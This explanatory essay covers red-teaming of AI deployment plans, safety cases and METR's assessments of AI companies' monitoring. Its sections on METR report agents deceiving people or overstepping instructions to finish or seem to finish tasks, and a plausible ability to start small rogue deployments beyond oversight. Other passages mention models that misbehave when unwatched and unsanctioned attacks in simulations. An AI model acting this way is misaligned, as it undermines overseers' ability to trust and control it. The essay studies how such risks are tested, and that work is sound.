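# Red-teaming a deployment plan with the real AI system, and whether such tests can show that a catastrophe is possible

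## What is being tested, and what counts as evidence

Red-teaming an AI deployment plan means giving people, or other AI systems, the job of making the plan fail, so that its owner learns of the weaknesses before they do real harm. Suppose a company plans to let a new model write and run code and read internal files on the company's own servers. The red team could attack that model on those servers, with the permissions it will have, the software that will monitor it and the staff who will respond to alarms. Or the team could attack last year's model in a mock-up of the network, which is cheaper and safer and can start months earlier. But if the older model copies files out of the mock-up, the company still has to argue that this result is evidence about the new model on the real servers.

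The deployment plan is the model together with its tools, permissions, safeguards, monitoring, staff and procedures for responding to problems. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, screening its inputs and outputs with a separate program (a classifier), or restricting who gets access. A stand-in is anything the team tests in place of the real thing. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass deaths, vast economic damage or lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Most of what red teams find, such as a chatbot insulting a customer, falls far short of that. Developers should fix such faults, but they are little evidence about whether a catastrophe is possible.

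### From war games to AI models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran Cold War simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set red teams to attack classified computer systems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon created formal red team units, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to argue against their own side's assumptions. So the term has long covered both breaking into systems and looking for flaws in a plan before anyone acts on it.

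AI developers adopted mainly the breaking-in part of red-teaming. OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In August 2023, thousands of people at DEF CON, a hacker conference, signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that such prompting is more like stress-testing software than like the work of a security red team, which emulates an actual attack.

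Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give the developer's view from that period. They valued outside testers above all for finding risks that no benchmark yet covered. For instance, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model would sometimes answer in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to, and OpenAI then built safeguards and automated tests for this. They also acknowledge that a finding describes one version of a model at one time, and that models change often after release. As models improve, testers also need more expertise to judge whether an output is dangerous.

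Majumdar et al. argue more harshly that, by concentrating on flaws in the model, the field has dropped the older practice of questioning the whole project, including its people and incentives. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) addresses the same gap from a security perspective. It treats AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, so that testers also attack the non-AI parts of a system. Testing a deployment plan, in the sense defined above, partly returns to the older practice.

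Developers do much of this work in-house. External testers include nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, an executive order of June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI submitted its Astra model, but the framework for the reviews is confidential and nobody has to publish the results. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the US center has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader, and has a budget of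 $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot currently assess what its staff have learned from real models.

### What a safety case has to argue

A test result is evidence about catastrophe only as part of an argument. That argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries have long written safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one for advanced AI would contain. It would require the developer to show that the chance of the system causing a catastrophe is below a threshold, such as 0.1%, during a fixed period of use in a particular setting. The level of harm that counts as a catastrophe is set in advance, for example at thousands of deaths or billions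 of dollars in damage. The system counts as a cause if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without its direct involvement.

The developer first describes the whole system, including the human reviewers, and then breaks "no catastrophe" down into outcomes that someone could check, such as "the model's weights do not leave the server". Next, the developer states assumptions about the setting, such as that thieves cannot access those weights. After that, the developer assesses the risk from each part of the system alone, and then from the ways the parts interact.

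Clymer and his co-authors classify the arguments by what would prevent a catastrophe. An inability argument is that the model could not cause one even without restrictions. A control argument is that safeguards would stop a model that might otherwise cause one. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not cause a catastrophe even though it could. For still more capable systems, they add deference, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

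The inability argument depends heavily on the red team. The team lists the strategies by which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe, then devises proxy tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The model has to fail these tasks even after its developers have fine-tuned it (trained it further) to succeed, and there must be reason to think that this elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, reached the model's limit. The inability has to last for the whole period of use. The red team also has to be about as good at thinking up strategies as the people and systems it stands in for. Any one of these premises can be false while the rest are true. The last may be the hardest to defend, since no team thinks of everything, and a clever user can combine a model with other software in ways that its testers never tried.

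A control argument needs all this and the real safeguards as well, because its claim is about them.

Because developers write safety cases about their own products, Clymer and colleagues recommend that an outside red team write an opposing "risk case" for evaluators to read alongside the safety case. They take the idea from an inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. The inquiry's author wanted safety paperwork to direct attention to what could go wrong. The same test can provide evidence for both documents.

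### What a stand-in replaces

The word "realistic" is too vague for comparing tests, because a test can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. A test can use a stand-in for the model, the task, the surroundings, the safeguards, the attacker or the stakes, and each substitution misleads in a different way.

An older model used in place of the real one is mostly just weaker, but an early version of the new model can cause errors in opposite directions. Ahmad and colleagues observe that snapshots without safeguards are generally harder to use and do not show everything the finished model can do. They also lack the finished model's refusals. A test with such a snapshot may therefore understate the released model's skill and overstate its willingness to help with harm.

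The most common substitute for the task is a question test, in which the model answers questions about a piece of work instead of doing it. Even when an AI agent does act, the scoring can substitute an easier task for the real one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of booking a flight. Older methods check whether the agent booked the right flight, so they will pass an agent that made a huge mistake in the process.

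A cyber range, a closed network built for practising or testing attacks, imitates a system's real surroundings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings of the test. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's judgement, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. But testing in real surroundings has drawbacks too. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each widening of scope, from a model to a system to several agents together, adds sources of variance to the result. Testers can reset a mock-up and run it a thousand times, so they may get more precise results from it than from the live system, but under conditions that differ slightly from the ones they want to learn about.

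Unfinished safeguards are hard to avoid in tests before release. According to the table of access types in OpenAI's paper, even a pre-release system with its main safeguards switched on may lack the enforcement of usage rules and the detection and response that protect the live product. Only the live product has all the safeguards, and the public can already use it by then. A company that deploys a model on its own servers can more easily avoid this problem, because it can run its actual monitoring and staffing before it gives the model any access that matters.

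The red team is also a substitute, either for real attackers or for a model that works against its owners. People forget this because the team looks like the real part of the exercise. It usually has little time. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days with Astra before release and got four, while a voluntary standard among evaluators describes 20 or more as often necessary. Real users together may spend far more effort. But Majumdar and colleagues point out that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so a team of specialists can also be a tougher opponent than most of the people it represents.

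Every test for catastrophe has to use a stand-in for what is at stake, even when it runs the real model on the real servers, because the team has to stop short of the harm itself. At DEF CON, one challenge was to make a model reveal a credit card number, and the number was fake. Similarly, car regulators drive a real car into a wall but put dummies in the seats, because the people are the one part of the crash that nobody may risk.

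The company in the opening example could change one of these things or nearly all of them. If it tests an older model in a mock-up, it replaces the model, the surroundings and probably the safeguards too. If that test finds no problems, the company can't tell which substitution was responsible.

### How far a result should move the odds

A test is worth running to the extent that its result would differ depending on whether the plan is dangerous. The Bayes factor puts a number on this. It is how many times more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true, and it tells people how to revise their opinion:

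odds after the test = odds before the test × Bayes factor

Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its plan has a flaw that could allow a catastrophe. Suppose also that a red team testing the real system would report a serious break-in 90% of the time if the flaw exists, and 10% of the time if it doesn't, because some break-ins look serious but could not lead to a catastrophe. Among 100 such plans, ten would have the flaw, and the team would report a break-in for nine of them. It would also report a break-in for nine of the ninety plans without the flaw. Half of the eighteen reports would be for flawed plans, so a report should raise the company's estimate from 10% to 50%. This multiplies the odds of a flaw by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1.

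If the team finds nothing, the odds of a hole are multiplied by 10/90, and its probability drops from 10% to about 1.2%. That is a large drop, but it does not amount to a safety case. To bring the probability down to 0.1%, the clean result would have to be 111 times as likely without the hole as with it.

Now suppose the team tests the older model in the mock-up, and that it would break in 30% of the time if the real plan has the hole and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A break-in is then only 1.5 times as likely with the hole as without it, so seeing one raises the probability of a hole from 10% to about 14%. A clean result lowers it to just under 9%. These percentages are invented, and in practice people have to estimate them, often badly. But they show how a stand-in can provide weaker evidence than the real thing, since either result changes the probability only slightly.

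The factor also helps people see where they disagree. Someone who started at 1% and accepts the factor of 9 ends at about 8%, far from the company's 50%, but the two disagree only about the starting point, not about the test. Factors from several tests can be multiplied if the results don't share a source of error. Ten clean runs in one mock-up do share one, because if the flaw is in something the mock-up lacks, none of the runs can find it.

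A successful break-in shows that there is at least one way through whatever the team attacked. Whether it could lead to mass deaths or a loss of control depends on further steps, which the team did not take and mostly could not have taken. A clean result, in which the team finds no way through, has to support a claim about every possible route, including those nobody tried, so its strength as evidence depends on how well the team searched. If the team worked on a stand-in, the strength of either result also depends on how much of it carries over to the real system, which researchers have been able to measure in a few cases.

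## Testing the whole deployment rather than the model alone

Two companies can run the same model and face different risks from it. One lets the model read a few folders, logs everything it does and pays someone to answer alarms at night. The other gives it a senior engineer's permissions and checks the logs only when something breaks. A test of the model alone would give both companies the same result. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that researches AI systems, made a similar point when he told NPR that it also matters what people use a model for and who gets access to it.

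A test of the model alone is equally likely to find no problems whether or not the deployment has a weakness in its permissions or its night shift. The result has a Bayes factor of 1 for such a weakness, so the company learns nothing about it, however skilled the testers are.

A hypothetical example shows how much the rest of the plan can matter. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks, and a company gives it a million tasks a year, which makes ten attempts a year on average. If monitoring and staff stop 90% of them, about one gets through every year, but if they stop 99.9%, about one gets through every hundred years. A test of the model can estimate only how often it makes an attempt. The number of tasks comes from the company's plans, and the share stopped depends on its software and staff. The calculation also assumes that monitors catch these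 attempts as reliably as ordinary mistakes, which would be false for a model that misbehaved only when it judged that nobody was looking. Testing only the model can therefore make a well-guarded plan look too dangerous or a careless one look too safe.

Developers also tend to test models late, often shortly before a public release. By then, their own staff may have been using the model for months on systems that hold the company's code. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release is not an adequate framework for managing the risk. A year later, METR tried assessing companies instead of models.

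### How METR assessed four companies

METR had already done something similar on a small scale in October 2025, when it reviewed a company report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. For that review, METR (2025) interviewed key Anthropic employees and received written answers to its questions. It also received existing internal documents, including the unredacted risk report and a draft critique of it by Anthropic's stress-testing team. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR announced that it would periodically assess each company as an entity and combine the results into public assessments of the industry.

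The first of these was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered the AI agents the four companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR ran its own evaluations on these models and on public ones, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval.

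METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), a summary for its supporters, says that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or a good guess at what an opponent would do.

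To assess motive, METR collected incidents from developers' published reports, companies' private accounts and its own tests, in which agents sometimes cheated. Faced with hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks meant to measure a model's inclinations, or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

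The evidence on opportunity was that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality. The best models also needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, so a monitor that reads this reasoning is likely to detect a harmful plan.

METR then asked whether the agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. They could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale if the company had actively investigated, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

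A small rogue deployment falls far short of a catastrophe, which would probably require the agents to last and grow. So METR's upper limit matters most for a safety case. That limit rests largely on what agents were bad at, which makes it mainly an inability argument in Clymer and colleagues' terms, and such an argument stops holding as models improve. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it published in May, two months after the period it had assessed.

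### What a stand-in would have missed

METR could have done a cheaper study with public models and a mock-up of a company network. Some of its conclusions would have survived.

Tests of public models alone would still have supported part of the claim about means. If a public model can finish a software project that takes an expert weeks, a stronger internal model probably can too. METR needed the internal models much more for its reassuring conclusion that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust. That conclusion is about the best model each company had, and no number of failures by last year's model would establish it.

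Later work by METR gives a rough idea of how misleading public models can be. From August to October 2026, it studied how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. Anthropic's document accompanying Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, while METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to its own figure including new models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three such models had finished training between July and October.

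The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is well inside the margin of error, but the shape of the trend changed more than the number. In the newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. That reading no longer fits when the internal models are included. But this comparison measures the speed of progress, and nobody has published the equivalent for the chance of a rogue deployment.

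To assess motive, METR relied on what agents had done during real work, some of which the companies had reported only privately. A mock-up would have been a poor substitute, because testers can build a scenario that tempts a model to misbehave, and METR chose to discount such staged evidence. METR knew of no agent seeking long-term power, but it would have learned of such a case only if a company had noticed it and passed it on.

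Opportunity depends almost entirely on the real company. A mock-up has only the monitoring software that testers put there, and it has no staff who might ignore an alarm. Even the finding that models need to reason in words relied on private information. METR concluded from information about each model's architecture that none of the companies' best models could do long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them out. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. An outsider could have measured how models perform when made to answer without reasoning, as METR did on four benchmarks, but would have had to guess at the rest.

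Researchers placed inside Anthropic, and later inside OpenAI, found weaknesses in the companies' internal monitoring of AI agents. An Anthropic employee proposed the three-week exercise at Anthropic separately from the larger assessment, and METR included its findings in the Frontier Risk Report. The exercise used the real monitors on the real systems, but a human researcher played the part of the AI. METR thinks this made the danger look greater than it was, because the researcher could make notes and plan in private, while a model does much of its planning in text that the company can monitor. METR judged that it would be very hard for current models to do what the researcher did. That judgement is plausible, but it again depends on models being unable to plan without writing the plan down.

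METR says its deep access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It has an interest in saying so, since it was writing to its funders, but the argument holds up for each part of the conclusion. A study of public models in a mock-up could have given reasonable support to the claim that agents might manage to start something small, but hardly any to the claim that they could not keep it going.

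### What the companies could keep out

The Frontier Risk Report includes only what METR could publish under its agreement with the four companies. METR discloses that any participant could leave without an announcement until it approved the use of its non-public information. Participants could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR sent them a draft of the public report a week before publication, for notice rather than approval, and made minor edits in response.

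Silent exit weakens a reassuring conclusion most. Suppose evaluators examine five companies to learn whether any of them has a flaw that would let its agents run beyond its control. The evaluators would find such a flaw 70% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if there were none. If no company can leave, a reassuring report comes out 30% of the time when the flaw exists and 90% of the time when it doesn't, so it is three times as likely without the flaw. A reader who initially thought there was a 10% chance of a flaw should lower that estimate to about 3.6%.

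Now suppose that a company that gets bad news withdraws half the time, and a reassuring report on the other four is published instead. Reassuring reports then appear 65% of the time with the flaw and 95% of the time without it. This makes a reassuring report only about 1.5 times as likely without the flaw as with it, down from 3 times, so it lowers the reader's estimate that the flaw exists from 10% to only about 7%. If companies with bad news always withdrew, every report would be reassuring and the estimate would stay at 10%.

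These numbers are also invented, and the effect depends on what readers know. If METR had named five companies in February and reported on four in May, readers could have taken the missing one as a warning. Under silent exit, nobody outside would notice that a company had left. The effect also depends on how many companies and tests are involved. When one company takes one test, the right to withhold a bad result doesn't make a good result more likely, so a published good result is as strong as evidence as it would be without that right. It is weaker evidence if the company can quietly try again with another evaluator, or if readers apply the result to companies that are not in the report.

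Redaction can also make an alarming report look mild. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. That helps, but it was METR's subjective judgement, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also admits that it pushed back on relatively few redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons is a drawback for anyone worried about catastrophe, because one badly monitored company could be enough to cause one, and readers cannot tell from a conclusion about all four which company that might be.

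All these pressures would tend to make the report more reassuring. The four companies could have left, but they stayed while METR wrote that agents like theirs could plausibly start a rogue deployment. The terms of access therefore give readers little reason to discount the report's alarming findings, but they are a reason to treat the reassuring ones as somewhat weaker than METR's wording suggests.

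METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies have given it free use of their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it needs the companies to keep letting it in. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, they feared that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that this fear had shaped some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings.

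METR also worked under stricter terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June 2026. It had access to the model and its raw reasoning through an interface, but METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Readers therefore can't tell what METR would have added if it hadn't needed approval.

The exercise inside OpenAI gave evaluators better access, but its terms were in one respect worse for the public. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in the Straits Times, reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The two could use internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff, but somebody accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page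 report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it had in use. They had not verified this, so the only evidence for the repairs is the company's word. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, and the evaluators assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July. By October, the summary described an outdated version of the system. The current version may well be better, but someone writing a safety case would need a second attack on the repaired system, both to test the patches and because two people who found several new weaknesses in three weeks probably did not find them all.

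### Trade secrets and the September pledges

The companies have reasons for wanting control. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about evaluators carrying proprietary information to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having company staff observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Another source said arguments keep arising because the facts a company guards most closely can be the same ones that show how risky its model is. There is also a safety argument for secrecy, since an exact account of how to get past a company's monitoring would help anyone who wanted to do so.

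METR's study of Anthropic's progress shows how much evidence secrecy can keep from readers. Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything, though METR could still disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

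So the public has METR's conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, without most of the grounds for it, and has to treat it as a kind of expert testimony. It is more trustworthy than a reassuring conclusion with the same redactions would be, because METR also published its criticism that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic may not have minded the main finding, since it was about to sell shares to the public and investors may like to read that it is moving twice as fast.

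In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised more open evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and the company spoke of "editorial independence". Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, which would work inside the company. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that access was to be "comparable to an employee's", but the details were not yet settled. At the end of the month, the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that included independent evaluation but gave no details of how to conduct it. More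 than 200 researchers signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

The negotiations went less smoothly. Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports.

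Ten days later Anthropic agreed to terms with METR that come close to the pledge. Reuters, in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what they cover. That right is probably the largest gain for readers over the spring pilot.

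METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. In the spring, METR gave the architecture as one reason for believing that models have to write out their reasoning, so its staff may still have to rely on what Anthropic chooses to tell them on that point. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.

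OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. According to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the access is "nothing like employee level".

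The scope is also much narrower than that of the Frontier Risk Report. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The scope of a second METR assessment, on monitoring, is still to be agreed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and cannot make public what it learns about internal-only models. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Apollo has the broadest brief, with six people working for four months. It will examine three questions about motive (whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests bring it out, and whether models have attempted it in internal use) and one about opportunity (whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it).

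None of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, as thezvi points out. That leaves out how people behave when something goes wrong, which is the part of a deployment plan that is hardest to imitate elsewhere. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots", but only two of the assessors seem free to talk to them. She added that nobody can read the company's internal Slack messages.

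Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

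Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, if Apollo learns a fact from an employee and cannot establish it independently, it may publish the fact only if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A report that lists several refusals would be weaker evidence of safety than one with none, even if both reached the same conclusion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

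## When the red team succeeds: from a test result to the claim that a catastrophe is possible

Even when a red team's report is published in full, readers have to work out what a successful attack means. Suppose a team builds a copy of a power company's office network and has an AI model attack it. A day later, the model has administrator control of every machine in the copy. The test is direct evidence for only a small part of the conclusion a reader might draw, that AI could black out the country and kill thousands of people, though that conclusion may be true.

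The narrowest claim is that the model can perform a harmful step, in this case taking over an office network. A larger claim is that somebody using the model could get from the office computers to the machinery that generates electricity, break it, and cause a blackout long enough to kill people. A third claim is that this is likely enough to act on. People use the word "possible" for all three claims, and also to mean only that nobody has ruled a catastrophe out. Two people can therefore agree on every fact of a test and still disagree about whether it showed that a catastrophe is possible.

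Whether a chance is large enough to act on depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of the highest chance of catastrophe a safety case should allow. A chain with a 1% chance of completion is unlikely, but that chance is still ten times the limit.

### Five premises

To get from the takeover of the copied network to a deadly blackout, someone has to defend five premises:

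1. The model really performed the step.
2. The test matched the real deployment where it matters.
3. The steps that nobody tested are feasible too.
4. Someone, or the model itself, would attempt the whole chain.
5. Defenders would not stop the attempt in time.

The easiest question to settle is whether the model really performed the step, because the evidence is in the test itself. A doubter may suspect that the model exploited a fault in the scoring program, that a tester helped it at a hard moment, or that the report describes the best of two hundred runs. Testers can answer by checking the final state of the network, reading the logs and publishing the number of runs. An attack that works once in two hundred tries still shows a real ability if failures have no consequences for the attacker. A scoring fault is a bigger problem because it can recur in every run, so more runs won't expose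 it.

The usual objection to the claim that a test matches reality is that the builders of the simulated network left out whatever would have stopped the attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has said much the same of its own cyber ranges, which in the spring of 2026 lacked active defenders and defensive software and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. One can reply that no test matches reality in every respect, and that a difference matters only if it would have changed the outcome. Some differences also make a test harder than the real thing. A model cut off from the internet can't look anything up, and a small network has fewer weak spots to find. But these handicaps don't offset the missing defenses if the real network has even one barrier that the model cannot pass. Anyone defending the claim therefore has to go through the differences one at a time and work out whether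 each makes the test easier or harder than reality.

The untested steps may also need different skills. Taking over office computers does not prove that a model can handle industrial machinery. Failures can also mislead. AISI has a range called Cooling Tower that imitates an industrial control system, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed it when a first version of the model made the attempt. But AISI found that the model had got stuck in the office-computing part, so the failure was little evidence about how well it could handle the industrial part. A later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

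Evidence for an untested step can come from elsewhere, such as another test or a past attack by people. The model need not do everything itself if a human accomplice can take over at the hard part. Combining evidence this way assumes that each step leaves the attacker where the next one starts. It is also risky to call a step infeasible because no expert can see how to do it. In one AISI project, a frontier model found, for under £150, a five-step route from an ordinary user's account to other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

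A red team's success is almost no evidence that anyone would attempt the chain, because somebody ordered the attack. AISI said that Mythos Preview attacked networks when testers "explicitly directed" it to and gave it access, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports. Few people want to kill thousands of strangers, but attempted break-ins are routine. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. It had to help with 337 of them, and 80 were nationally significant. The NCSC has since seen a marked rise in attacks that use AI, though IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* adds that these exploited old weaknesses and that the only advantages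 they gave attackers over ordinary criminals were speed, persistence and low cost.

These figures support the claim that people will use AI to break into networks, but they are much weaker evidence that people will use it to cause a catastrophe, since most attackers want money or information. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges AI unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals. The model itself might also try to cause a catastrophe, a worry that grew when AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

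Testers leave out defenders more often than anything else. On a real network, staff can notice an intruder, disconnect machines and restore backups. But noticing an intruder helps only if someone acts before the harm is done, and a model can work overnight at a company with no night staff. In November 2026 an attack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, although investigators had not finished their work. The defenders failed to prevent the disruption, yet benefit and pension payments went out as normal. So an argument that a catastrophe is possible has to show that defenders would fail to keep the attacker out and that nothing they could do afterwards would prevent the catastrophe.

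### Why the test has to stop early

A red team's attack has to leave out the harm itself. The team can break one machine, or rehearse the emergency response on paper, but it cannot black out a country. Testers often have to stop well before that point for fear of side effects. For example, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents had acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

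The gap between where a test stops and the catastrophe itself sometimes hardly matters. For example, we know what would happen to patients on ventilators if a hospital lost all power, so a test doesn't need to cut it. But when the later steps are in real doubt, stopping early limits how much a red team's success can raise the estimated probability of the whole chain.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can take over the office network, and a 1% chance that all the later steps would then work. Their estimate for the whole chain is 0.5%. If a flawless test then shows the takeover, the estimate rises to 1%, and no test of the takeover alone could push it higher. If they had given the takeover only a 5% chance, their estimate for the chain would have started at 0.05%, and the same test would have multiplied it by twenty. Proving a step to which someone gave probability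 *p* can multiply their estimate for the chain by at most 1/*p*, as long as the success doesn't change their opinion of the later steps. Often the success should make the later steps seem a little more likely to work, because a model that is surprisingly good at one kind of attack is probably better than expected at others.

A red team's success therefore matters most when it surprises people. It helps to ask what they believed beforehand, but reports of successful attacks seldom record this.

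### A generator in Idaho

In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested whether a cyber attack could destroy a large machine. In the Aurora test, they sent only digital commands to a real 2.25-megawatt diesel generator. The generator shook, shed parts, poured out smoke and was beyond repair within about three minutes, including pauses to check the damage. CNN broadcast video of the test that September.

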